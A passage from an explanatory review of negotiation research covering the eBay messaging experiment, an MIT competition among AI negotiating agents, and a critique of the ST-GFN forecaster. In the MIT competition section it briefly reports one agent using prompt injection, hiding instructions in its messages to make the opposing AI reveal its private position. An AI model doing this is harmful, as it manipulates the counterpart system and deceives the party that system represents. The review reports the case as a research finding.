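The correlations also don't show that the tactics cause the results. The label for appeals to fairness covers remarks like "That would leave me with no water", which a player makes after receiving a poor offer. The poor offer could explain the complaint, the low score and the dislike. Players tended to use the same tactics as their partners (the correlation for arguing from one's own need was 0.355), so a player's count partly reflects what their partner did.

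Emotion in the text is a stronger signal, at least for how people feel afterwards. In *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021), the camping survey's data on each player, including age, gender, personality and SVO, explained 2.4% of the variation in satisfaction and 4.1% of the variation in liking for the partner. Adding a language model's scores for the emotion in both players' messages raised these shares to 12.5% and 20.0%. SVO on its own had no significant link to satisfaction or liking.

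Those percentages measure how well the formula fits the players it was derived from, so they probably overstate how well it would predict outcomes for new players. The scores also cover the whole dialogue, including any anger a player expressed on seeing a bad deal take shape. The model seems to have mislabeled some ordinary arguments about camping supplies as anger, since the words most typical of the messages it scored as angry were "cold", "no", "need", "thirsty" and "hungry".

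### Warmth among AI negotiators

Another study of talk and outcomes is far larger than the camping one, but its negotiators were all AI agents. Curhan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for agents that bargained with each other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, analysed 180,098 of these negotiations.

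GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pushing one's own interests). Warm agents earned more points, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents claimed more value in the price negotiations.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than less dominant ones. Warm agents still came out ahead overall because they reached agreement more often. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earns 50 points per deal, while a cold one reaches a deal in 70% and earns 60. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the cold one 42.

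If warm agents rescue negotiations that would otherwise have failed, some of those extra deals probably had little to offer either side. They would lower warm agents' average result in a comparison of completed deals, even if warmth never worsened their result in a particular negotiation.

Vaccaro and colleagues also searched the transcripts for features of language. Questions, gratitude and positive words were associated with reaching a deal, and long conversations with failure. However, they used complete transcripts, and agents may thank each other because they have just agreed. Length may also reflect an unwillingness to compromise, which they suggest is why dominant agents talked for longer. They didn't test how well the opening messages would predict the result.

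Every agent met every other agent, so warm agents didn't simply face easier opponents. But people chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways. A firmer test would change only the warmth of a prompt and run both versions against the same opponents.

Some successful tactics had little to do with warmth. One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection, slipping instructions into its messages to make the other AI reveal its private position, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. Another agent reasoned step by step about its goals and limits before bargaining and hid this reasoning from the other side. It earned the most points in multi-issue negotiations, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied.

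In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article from MIT's business school, Curhan cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has much more power, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold. If so, how well friendly words predict a deal depends on each side's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which the dialogue may never mention.

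### Does talking cause more deals?

A change on eBay's German site comes closer to a test of cause and effect. Buyers there could offer less than the listed price, and sellers could accept, decline or make a counter-offer, but neither could write messages until May 23, 2016. eBay then let people on its website, but not buyers on its mobile app, add a message of up to 250 characters to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, compared the two groups before and after the change, using 3.3 million negotiations.

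A simple comparison of negotiations with and without messages gives the wrong answer about the effect of messages. About 44% of all negotiations ended in a sale, compared with about 31% of those in which the buyer sent a message and 23% of those in which the seller did. A forecasting model trained on these records would correctly predict that a sale is less likely when there is a message.

People tend to write messages when a sale is already unlikely. Messages were more common for expensive goods, which are harder to sell by bargaining. "Not" and "unfortunately" were among the ten most common words in sellers' messages, which suggests that many were explaining a refusal.

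The comparison between website and app avoids this problem, because eBay decided who could send messages. After the change, the success rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points more on the website than on the app. The two groups had followed the same trend in the six weeks before the change, which makes it more likely that messaging caused the difference.

The 0.4-point increase is an average over all website negotiations, but only about one in eighteen included a message. If the new feature affected only those, its effect on them would be about eighteen times larger, or 7.7 points. Roughly 56% of all negotiations failed, so Backus and colleagues describe this as a 14% cut in failures among people who used messages. The data are consistent with an effect of anywhere from about 3 to 12 points. The estimate may be too low, because a sale arranged through messages but made outside eBay would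 count as a failure.

The effect took about four weeks to reach its full size, although people started sending messages within days. Backus and colleagues think that sellers were learning what to write. The messages of frequent sellers became more alike over ten weeks, while those of buyers, most of whom appeared only once or twice, did not. Messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were also more likely to succeed. This is again a correlation, and experienced sellers may also differ in their prices and goods. The experiment shows that being able to send messages helps, but not which words help.

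Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem sets a limit on how many worthwhile deals two self-interested parties can close when each hides its own value. Economists have shown that letting the parties talk first doesn't raise this limit. But in a laboratory experiment that Backus and colleagues describe, people who could exchange messages did better than the limit allows, perhaps because many of them were more honest than the theory assumes.

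The eBay data can't show whether the same thing happened there. Nobody recorded the lowest price each seller would have accepted or the highest each buyer would have paid, so Backus and colleagues can't tell which of the failed negotiations could have ended in a deal.

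## How can one model combine the dialogue with the state of the game?

Researchers who design a bargaining game know what each player privately wants, so a forecaster trained on their corpora can use the game state as well as the dialogue. It needs both to predict payoffs. In the camping example from CaSiNo, P1, who ranked water first, food second and firewood last, left with three packages of water and one of food, worth 19 points. A player with the opposite ranking would have scored 13 for the same packages.

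| P1's share | If P1 ranks water first, firewood last | If P1 ranks firewood first, water last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 water, 1 food | 19 | 13 |
| 3 firewood, 1 food | 13 | 19 |

A program that scores the dialogue and the game state separately, then adds the two scores, can't learn this table. Every row and column averages 16, so its best prediction is 16 each time, which is always 3 points off. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) calls such programs multimodally additive, where a modality is a kind of input such as text or images. To do better, a program has to interpret the words in light of the numbers.

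### Ways to join two inputs

In *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, Arevalo and colleagues (2017) tackled a similar problem, predicting a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. They distinguish late fusion, in which separate models each make a prediction and a rule such as averaging combines them, from early fusion, in which one model works on the features of both inputs together. Averaging is additive, so late fusion by averaging fails on the camping table.

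The simplest early fusion is concatenation, which joins the two lists of features end to end. The model that then processes the combined list matters more. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so it is still additive. A neural network with a nonlinear layer can learn how the two inputs interact, although it may not do so from a small corpus.

Negotiation software has used concatenation to combine different kinds of information. Lewis and colleagues encoded a player's goals as six whole numbers, the count and value of each kind of object, and concatenated that encoding with every word their network processed. DialoGraph, which Joshi and colleagues trained on Craigslist sales, concatenates a summary of the messages with summaries of the tactics and of each message's basic function. All three summaries describe the dialogue, and the graph of tactics holds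 no budgets or private values, so DialoGraph leaves out the game state.

Arevalo and colleagues used a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for each case and uses to scale a signal:

h = z × h(poster) + (1 − z) × h(plot)

Here h(poster) and h(plot) are features that the network computes from each input, with values between −1 and 1, and z is the gate. The network computes a separate z for each feature from the poster and plot together. If a poster feature is 0.6, the matching plot feature is 0.8 and z is 0.97, then h is 0.97 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.582 + 0.024 = 0.606, and about 96% of it comes from the poster. Since the two weights, z and 1 − z, add up to 1, the gate measures the relative weight of each input.

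### ST-GFN step by step

Singh's Semantic-Temporal Graph Fusion Network (ST-GFN), a forecaster from May 2026, combines a dialogue with a small graph of the two parties, using concatenation and a gate.

The program uses ten messages per dialogue. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, turns each message into a list of 768 numbers. Singh keeps RoBERTa frozen, meaning that training on the negotiations doesn't change it. This lowers the risk that the program memorises a small corpus, but RoBERTa then can't learn to preserve the details that matter most here, such as the difference between "2 food" and "3 food".

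The graph has two nodes, one for each party, and each node holds six numbers. Singh says that these typically cover a party's alternative to a deal (BATNA), budget, role, SVO and priorities among the items, but doesn't list the six. Neither DealOrNoDeal nor CaSiNo has budgets, DealOrNoDeal has no SVO labels, and every CaSiNo player gets the same 5 points for walking away. Singh describes the CaSiNo players as a "Camp Manager" and a "Unit Ranger" with role-specific constraints, whereas Chawla and colleagues describe two campsite neighbours in a deliberately symmetric task. Of the features Singh names, only the priorities and the SVO label vary between CaSiNo players.

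An edge from each party to the other carries a trust score, which Singh typically derives from SVO. But SVO describes a person's own preferences, whereas trust is about how they expect someone else to behave. Singh gives no formula for the score and doesn't explain what replaces SVO on DealOrNoDeal.

A graph attention network then updates each party's numbers using the other's. In a standard layer of this kind, the new description of party A is a weighted mixture:

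new A = α(A,A) × W x(A) + α(A,B) × W x(B)

The lists x(A) and x(B) each hold one party's six numbers, and W is a table of learned weights that converts six numbers into a longer list. The network calculates the shares α(A,A) and α(A,B), which add up to 1, by comparing the two parties. ST-GFN does this twice in parallel with separate weights. Singh writes the step only as a function of the nodes, edges and trust scores, so it isn't clear how a high trust score changes the mixture, or how the two updated descriptions become one list for the next step.

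Then the program joins the two streams. Call the RoBERTa list for message k tₖ and the graph's list g. The fusion takes three lines:

cₖ = [tₖ ; g]

zₖ = σ(W₁cₖ + b₁)

fₖ = zₖ ⊙ ReLU(W₂cₖ + b₂)

The first line is a concatenation. In the second, W₁ and b₁ are learned weights and a learned constant, and the sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, which gives the gate, zₖ. In the third, W₂ and b₂ are a second set of learned weights and constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes the layer nonlinear, so ST-GFN can in principle learn the camping table. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, so the gate scales every number in the projected list. The result, fₖ, is the fused description of message k.

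The graph's list g has no k because it is the same for every message. Offers change as the parties talk, but ST-GFN receives them only through the RoBERTa vectors, so it has no separate record of the current offers.

Finally, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the fused lists in order, updating a running memory after each one, and outputs the probability of a deal and the two payoffs. Training reduces the errors in the deal probability and the payoffs, along with a penalty for misjudging the gap between the payoffs. Because failed talks are rare, Singh repeated them in the training data until they were about as common as deals, but left the test data unchanged. The reported scores are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

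### What a gate value of 0.97 means

The gate averaged 0.73 on CaSiNo and 0.97 on DealOrNoDeal. Singh interprets this to mean that the program relied roughly 73% on language and 27% on strategy for CaSiNo, and almost entirely on language for DealOrNoDeal. Singh takes the difference as evidence that the program adapts to the kind of negotiation.

The formula doesn't support this reading, because the gate in ST-GFN multiplies a single list that already mixes both inputs, whereas the gate in the film-genre network divides the result between them. Suppose one number in that list is 0.5 × (a text feature) + 2 × (a graph feature). If the features are 1 and 3, the total is 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. A gate of 0.97 passes on about 6.3, and 92% of that comes from the game state. How much each stream contributes depends on the weights W₂, which Singh doesn't report.

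A gate near zero shrinks both the language and strategy streams, so the LSTM receives less of everything from that turn. It therefore seems more natural to read the gate as a possible measure of how much a message matters. Singh instead counts turns with a gate above 0.6 as dominated by language (79% of CaSiNo turns) and turns below 0.4 as dominated by strategy (3%).

The average is also partly arbitrary. If the gate had the same value at every turn, the network could absorb that value into W₂ and b₂, set the gate to 1 and make identical predictions. Variation from turn to turn carries information, and on CaSiNo the gate had a standard deviation of 0.157. On DealOrNoDeal, the average of 0.97 leaves little room for variation, so ST-GFN comes close to concatenation followed by one nonlinear layer.

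Singh also reports that the gate fluctuated more in failed CaSiNo talks than in successful ones. The whole corpus has 36 walk-aways, and only some of them are in the test set, so a handful of conversations may account for this pattern.

### How well it predicts deals

Singh compared ST-GFN with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and with a version of ST-GFN without the penalty on the payoff gap. The table adds a baseline that always predicts a deal, calculated from the corpora's published deal rates. The payoff error is the average difference between predicted and actual points, where the maximum score is 36 points in CaSiNo and 10 in DealOrNoDeal.

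| Corpus | Model | Accuracy | F1 for deals | Payoff error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | Always "deal" | 0.965 | 0.982 | |
| CaSiNo | Logistic regression | 0.961 | 0.980 | 11.43 |
| CaSiNo | ST-GFN, no gap penalty | 0.956 | 0.978 | 2.56 |
| CaSiNo | ST-GFN | 0.955 | 0.977 | 2.90 |
| DealOrNoDeal | Always "deal" | 0.801 | 0.890 | |
| DealOrNoDeal | Logistic regression | 0.803 | 0.869 | 2.62 |
| DealOrNoDeal | ST-GFN, no gap penalty | 0.843 | 0.898 | 2.04 |
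| DealOrNoDeal | ST-GFN | 0.844 | 0.898 | 2.10 |

On CaSiNo, no model beats always guessing a deal, and ST-GFN's scores show that it recognises few failed talks, if any. A program that never correctly identifies a failure has an F1 of 2*a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is its accuracy. At the same accuracy, any correctly identified failure would lower the F1. For ST-GFN, the formula gives 2 × 0.9553 / 1.9553 = 0.9771, which is the F1 that Singh reports. Allowing for rounding, ST-GFN could have correctly identified at most about one failure in every 200 dialogues, out of about seven. Repeating the failed talks during training evidently didn't teach it to recognise new ones.

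Singh concludes from the similar accuracies that language alone is often enough to detect agreement. But all the models would also score about the same if none of them had learned to detect failures. The supporting significance test, with a p-value of 0.250, adds little. If Singh compared the models over the five runs, the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.0625, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

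ST-GFN does learn something on DealOrNoDeal, where it is about four points more accurate than both logistic regression and always guessing a deal. Each model's accuracy and F1 are enough to work out roughly which kinds of mistake it makes, assuming that 80.1% of the test dialogues end in a deal, as in the whole corpus.

| DealOrNoDeal | Logistic regression | ST-GFN |
|---|---|---|
| Deals correctly labelled | 82% | 86% |
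| Failures caught | 74% | 77% |
| Failure warnings that were right | 50% | 58% |

Logistic regression detects about three quarters of the failed negotiations, while always predicting a deal detects none. Its accuracy of 0.803 does not reflect this difference. ST-GFN's advantage comes mostly from fewer false alarms.

Conversation length may explain part of both models' success. DealOrNoDeal players had to take ten turns before declaring a deadlock, and ST-GFN uses ten turns per dialogue, so a program could identify many failed negotiations just by checking whether all ten turns are filled.

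### How well it predicts payoffs

Payoff errors fall by about 75% on CaSiNo and 20% on DealOrNoDeal. The larger drop on CaSiNo is due in large part to a weak baseline. Logistic regression normally outputs the probability of a category, and Singh doesn't explain how it produced payoffs here or whether its input was the dialogue, the game state or both.

Its error of 11.43 points is probably worse than the error from guessing 18 points, half the maximum, for every player. That guess would be off by 11.43 on average only if a typical deal gave one player about 29 points and the other 7. The example pair finished with 19 and 22, so guessing 18 for both is off by 2.5 points on average, less than ST-GFN's average error of 2.90. One pair isn't enough evidence to compare the two methods, but a constant guess is the obvious baseline for predicting payoffs, as always guessing a deal is for predicting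 deals, and Singh reports neither.

ST-GFN could also have done much better, because the final split and each player's priorities are enough to calculate the payoffs exactly. Its error of 2.90 points is more than half the value of a player's favourite package. ST-GFN may be predicting the split roughly correctly, or it may be predicting typical payoffs for each combination of priorities and making little use of the dialogue.

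### Did the program see the ending?

Both results depend on whether the ten messages included the end of the conversation. Singh presents ST-GFN as a forecaster but never mentions hiding the final turns. Lewis and colleagues report an average of 6.6 turns per DealOrNoDeal dialogue, so ten turns usually cover the whole conversation, including any message accepting a deal.

CaSiNo dialogues are longer, averaging 11.6 messages, and Singh doesn't say whether the program used the first ten or the last ten. Even the first ten can include the final deal. In the example dialogue, P1 spells out the whole split in the ninth message and P2 agrees to it in the tenth. After P1's last message, P2 formally submits the deal and P1 accepts it. If the program had received those two steps as text, telling deals from failures would have been trivial. It detected almost no walk-aways, which suggests that it either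 didn't receive those steps or didn't learn what they meant.

The payoff results may therefore measure how well ST-GFN reads an agreement the parties have already made. Singh reports no results by stage of the conversation.

### What happens when researchers remove an input

Singh writes that ST-GFN is a "substantial improvement over text-only baselines", but doesn't report results for a text-only version, a graph-only version, or one that concatenates the streams without the gate. The gains on DealOrNoDeal could therefore come from the game state, from RoBERTa or from the LSTM's record of the order of messages.

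*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) did make such comparisons. It predicted an AI agent's next move in two negotiation games. In one, two agents divide a sum of money that shrinks with delay, and in the other, they haggle over the price of a single good. The training data came from a tournament among 13 leading language models. The test data came from 91 agents that student teams built for a university competition, all using models from the Gemini 2.5 family but with different prompts and rules.

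Shapira and colleagues represented each decision point as a row in a table. Game-state columns held the public rules, the round and the offers so far. Text columns held a numerical summary of the dialogue. A third group of columns came from the Observer, a small frozen language model. They prompted it with the public game state and the dialogue, discarded its answer and kept the numbers from one of its internal layers. A general-purpose prediction model for tables then used these rows, together with 16 earlier games by the same agent, to estimate whether the agent would accept the current offer.

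The measure of success is the area under the ROC curve, on which random guessing scores 0.5. Every version below also includes a marker that identifies the agent.

| Inputs | Dividing money | Haggling over a price |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.583 | 0.621 |
| Game state | 0.796 | 0.779 |
| Game state and text | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Text and Observer | 0.778 | 0.615 |
| Game state, text and Observer | 0.831 | 0.826 |

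Most of the model's performance comes from the game state. Adding the text summary made no real difference when agents divided money and raised the score by 2.4 points when they haggled. Adding the Observer raised the score by a further 4.0 points for dividing money and 2.3 for haggling. Because the Observer's prompt includes the game state, its gains may come partly from a better encoding of the offers, and not only from the dialogue.

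This is good evidence that a forecaster benefits from having the offers as numbers, which ST-GFN lacks, but weaker evidence for ST-GFN's design. Shapira and colleagues hid all private values from their models, so their game state contains none of the hidden limits that Singh's graph is meant to supply. They also predicted single decisions by AI agents, whereas Singh predicted the final results of negotiations between people.

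A later paper, *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026), did measure the effect of removing the dialogue, using the same two corpora. Its program recommends a division of the items to both parties. The program combines the dialogue with the state of the game through cross-attention, in which the features of one input determine how much weight each part of the other gets. Singh measured the quality of the recommendations by adding the two players' payoffs, each as a share of what that player would get from taking everything.

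| Corpus | With dialogue | Without dialogue | With a frozen RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 1.076 | 1.076 | 1.073 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 1.351 | 1.347 | 1.356 |

The dialogue made no measurable difference, and replacing the text encoder with a frozen RoBERTa, the model that ST-GFN uses, didn't help either. This is less surprising for a recommender than for a forecaster, because someone who knows both players' values can find a good division without hearing them talk, but can't know which division they chose. The recommender also worked with a simpler game, in which each kind of item goes entirely to one player, leaving eight possible divisions.

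To make the dialogue matter, Singh then built an artificial test in which some players declared a false ranking, with their top two items swapped, while the dialogue contained the true one. The version with the dialogue did better by 0.008 to 0.015, and Singh concludes that the design can use language when the language is informative. However, the advantage was there even when nobody misstated their ranking, and it didn't grow as more players did. If the program had been using the dialogue to correct false declarations, the advantage should have been largest when every declaration was false. Singh also found that the version with dialogue was no better at giving each item to the player who really valued it more.

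In the same paper, Singh tested whether a graph helps by replacing the graph encoder with a simple network that processes each player's features separately. On CaSiNo, the recommendations scored 0.930 with the simple network and 0.931 with the original kind of graph attention network. On DealOrNoDeal, they scored 1.212 and 1.227, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A newer kind of graph attention, which compares the two players' features more directly, did much better, scoring 1.071 on CaSiNo and 1.351 on DealOrNoDeal, but those scores come from a separate set of experiments, so the comparison is less clean. Singh doesn't cite a particular version of graph attention in the ST-GFN paper, so it isn't clear which of these results applies to it.

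### Comparisons that would settle the question

To find out whether the game state improves ST-GFN's forecasts, Singh could train four versions: text only, graph only, both inputs concatenated, and both combined with the gate. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the test dialogues. Joshi and colleagues did this with DialoGraph, using the same language model in every version and changing only the part that encodes the tactics. A fifth version, with current offers as numbers, would test whether Shapira and colleagues' main finding also holds in human negotiations.

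These versions need to be compared with simple baselines. For predicting deals, the baselines are always guessing a deal and, on DealOrNoDeal, guessing from the number of turns alone. For predicting payoffs, they are a constant guess and a program that multiplies the last offer in the dialogue by each player's values. On CaSiNo, the researcher should also use cross-validation, so that every dialogue is tested, and report how many of the 36 walk-aways the model identifies. Singh lists the area under the ROC curve among the measures used but reports no values for it.

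The programs should also make their forecasts after a fixed number of messages, with the formal steps of submitting, accepting and walking away removed. The game state, if it helps, should probably help most at the beginning, when the players have said little but their priorities already determine how much they can gain. By the end, the text contains the split, and the programs need the game state only to convert it into points.

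The 2020 study of cross-modal interactions offers a test that requires no new training. A researcher runs the finished model on every possible pairing of a dialogue with a game state, including pairs that come from different negotiations. For each real negotiation, the researcher then calculates a purely additive prediction:

additive prediction = average for this dialogue over all game states + average for this game state over all dialogues − overall average

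For each of the four cells of the camping table, this gives 16 + 16 − 16 = 16. The model gains from interpreting the words in light of the numbers if its own predictions on a real test set are much more accurate than the additive ones, and gains nothing if the two are equally accurate. Computing the additive predictions for 200 test dialogues takes 40,000 runs, which is manageable for a network as small as ST-GFN because RoBERTa needs to process each message only once.

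ST-GFN receives both parties' private facts, which suits a researcher or a mediator whom both sides trust. A negotiator knows only their own. Blanking the other party's node in the graph would show how much of ST-GFN's accuracy depends on information a negotiator lacks.

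## Can a system infer what the other side is hiding?

A negotiator can estimate the other party's private facts from what that party says and offers. The estimate starts as a guess, such as a range of likely limits, and Bayes' rule gives how much each message should change it. A remark is evidence for a hidden fact to the extent that people make the remark more often when the fact is true than when it is false.

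### What a claim is worth

Suppose a seller thinks a buyer's limit is equally likely to be 90 or 110. Buyers with a limit of 90 always say "90 is my limit". Buyers with a limit of 110 say the same thing 60% of the time, hoping for a lower price. Out of 200 such buyers, 100 honest ones and 60 bluffers make the claim, so the chance that a buyer who makes it has a limit of 110 is

60 / (100 + 60) = 37.5%

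The claim lowers the chance from 50% but doesn't rule out a bluff. The 40 buyers who don't make the claim all have a limit of 110, so not making it reveals their limit.

The new estimate may not change what the seller should do. Suppose the seller's minimum is 80, the seller can name only one final price, and a buyer accepts any price up to their limit. Asking for 90 earns 10 for certain. Asking for 110 has a 37.5% chance of earning 30, which averages 11.25, so the seller should ask for 110, just as before the claim. If only 40% of the buyers with a limit of 110 bluffed, the chance of a buyer accepting 110 would fall to 40/140, or 28.6%, and asking for 90 would be better.

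The seller also has to guess how often buyers bluff. A seller who trusts every claim puts the chance that the buyer's limit is 110 at zero, while one who thinks every buyer with that limit bluffs leaves it at 50%. A buyer who has bluffed once will probably repeat the bluff, so hearing the claim a second time adds little information. If the seller treats it as fresh evidence, the estimate drops to 36/136, or about 26%, and the seller wrongly asks for 90.

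Offers can be more reliable evidence of a hidden limit than claims. A buyer who bids 95 can't have a limit of 90, unless the bid is a mistake. A bid of 70 reveals much less, because a buyer with a limit of 90 and a buyer with a higher limit might both make it.

### Reading priorities from a conversation

In the camping game, each player privately ranks food, water and firewood, so there are only six possible orders. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) trains a program to infer the partner's order from an unfinished conversation. After each message from the partner, the program gives every item a score between 0 and 1. For each pair of items, it is penalised in training unless the one the partner values more scores at least 0.3 higher. If the partner prefers water to food and the program scores them 0.6 and 0.5, water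 leads by only 0.1, so the penalty is 0.2.

The camping corpus is small, so the researchers also trained on players' written reasons for needing each item, collected before they negotiated, and on DealOrNoDeal, with its books, hats and balls renamed as camping supplies. The table gives the results after five messages from the partner.

| Method | Whole order right | Top priority right |
|---|---|---|
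| Random guess | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| Word counts | 28.5% | 53.4% |
| Trained on DealOrNoDeal only | 45.2% | 68.1% |
| Trained on camping dialogues only | 60.1% | 82.0% |
| Trained on all three sources | 63.6% | 82.8% |

The extra sources added only 3.5 points, about as much as the results varied between test splits. They helped more when camping data was scarce. With half the camping dialogues, the program that used all three sources did as well as one trained on only the full camping set.

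One of the researchers tried the task on 100 dialogues and got the whole order right 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the program. Some conversations contain few clues because players make small talk, discuss only their favourite item, or, out of sympathy, give up something they want.

The program did better when the two players had similar priorities (68.8%) than when their priorities differed most (60.3%). Chawla and colleagues expected this, because players who compete for the same items talk more about what they want. But players with different priorities have the most to gain from learning what the other wants.

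*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose language models on 35 tasks built from four collections of negotiations. GPT-4 was the best model at inferring the partner's priorities. As it saw more of the conversation, it got better at this but worse at reporting its own priorities, which were in its prompt. The models also struggled to use what they had read. In one case, a partner offered to give up all the firewood, and the models' counter-offers ignored it.

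*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used 395 camping dialogues, with questions after every round about what each player wanted and what each believed the other wanted. GPT-4 correctly answered 63.3% of the questions about wants and 58.2% of those about beliefs, while people answered 91.1% of each kind correctly. GPT-4 tracked a player's wants correctly through the whole conversation in 17.7% of dialogues, compared with 75.4% for people. A common mistake was to name an item before the players had revealed a preference.

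GPT-4's 63.3% and the 2022 program's 63.6% measure different things. The 2022 program had to predict the ranking that the researchers had assigned. Chan and colleagues scored the models against what human readers thought the conversation implied so far. In one dialogue, the readers' label for a player's top item changed from food to firewood after an offer, although the player's real ranking stayed the same. A model can therefore score well on Chan and colleagues' benchmark while being wrong about the player's real ranking.

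### Missing the issue on which both sides agree

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested inferences about the other side against the hidden facts in 160 negotiations between AI agents from two unnamed model families. Each negotiation concerned a job offer or a supply contract with five issues and five options per issue, giving 3,125 possible packages. Each side had a private table of points adding up to 100.

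Two of the issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so the agents could gain by trading them. The sides directly conflicted on another issue, and a fourth mattered little to either. On the remaining issue, both sides wanted the same option, as when an employer and a recruit both want an early start date.

The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations. The table compares their deals with a package picked at random from those that both sides would accept.

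| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Possible joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best option on the shared-interest issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Only one of the 154 deals was Pareto optimal, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Even a package one step away from efficient fails this test, so the share of joint value lost better shows how much the agents missed. On that measure, they did slightly better than the random package.

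The agents' failure on the shared-interest issue is harder to excuse, because neither side had to give up anything to get the option both wanted. They missed it in 76.6% of deals, about as often as the random package did.

To find out what the agents had understood, Li and colleagues gave the finished transcripts to a language model and asked it to describe the other side. It correctly identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, against 20% for random guessing, and identified the shared-interest issue 36.9% of the time. Its average confidence was almost the same when it was right (0.537) as when it was wrong (0.520).

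The system's estimates of the other side's limit were off by 22.9 points on average. Each limit was 30% of the most that a side could score, so both limits should be about 30 points. A negotiator who assumed the other side's limit matched their own would have been nearly right.

The researchers then changed the points assigned to the model reading the transcript, while keeping the transcript the same. The model named the negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its points matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. Its answers were partly biased toward its own priorities, as people's also tend to be. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference to accuracy on the top priority.

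Dishonesty doesn't seem to explain the poor deals. The researchers told some pairs to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed others to misrepresent them. The pairs told to be truthful lost 19.5% of the possible value and the others lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A single model answered all the questions about the transcripts, and another model might project its own stake more or less than this one did. The finding that the deals were poor doesn't depend on the model's answers.

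### Knowing the other side's priorities without gaining from it

If agents' only difficulty were inferring the other side's priorities, telling them those priorities should fix it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built on the language model Qwen3-235B, which negotiated the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, delivery date, model and warranty, and each agent had its own private weights for them. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one or both. The prompt also explained how to use the summary, for example by demanding something in return for whatever the other side most needed.

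A score of 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Combined | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, a measure of how much the difference varies by chance. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the information hurt the seller.

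The scores seem to cover only completed deals. If so, counting each failed negotiation as zero gives a combined score of about 0.87 when the seller is informed, compared with 0.95 when neither side has the information. However, the nine extra failures in 100 negotiations could be due to chance.

The agents did notice the information. Another language model read each agent's written reasoning and extracted what the agent believed the other side wanted. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers scored above 0.7 on a measure of whether these beliefs matched the seller's five most important terms. Since the list was in their prompt, this mostly shows that they read it. Agents without the list also did better than chance, so they inferred something from the conversation.

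Cosentino and colleagues then checked whether each new offer gave the other side something the agent believed they wanted, and whether it also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. A good trade does both, as when a seller adds a warranty and raises the price. In most conditions, the agents got roughly nothing in return for their concessions, or ended up worse off on their own priorities.

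When the two sides wanted different options on the model, interior, warranty or service package, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got about the same price as those who didn't, within $1,000 on average. The final price correlated much more closely with the first price either side proposed than with how much either side cared about price.

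The researchers also had both agents write down a trade before each offer, naming something to give and something to ask for in return. When both agents knew each other's priorities, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to Pareto optimal. In one exchange, the two agents' proposals each made sense alone but conflicted with each other. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller then offered to include accessories but wanted the allowance back at $5,000.

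The prompt may partly explain this, since it told every agent that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider reasonable offers, which could encourage concessions. But the buyers had the same instructions, and they tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. With a different model, DeepSeek-R1, buyers made concessions too, and telling the seller about the buyer's priorities again helped the buyer, by 0.070.

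Knowing priorities did help the pair as a whole. When agents in the trade-plan experiment negotiated without the plans, deals between two informed agents were closer to Pareto optimal than those between uninformed agents (an average distance of 0.053, compared with 0.084). A mediator who can infer both sides' priorities might therefore achieve more with that information than either negotiator does.

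### Lies about the limit

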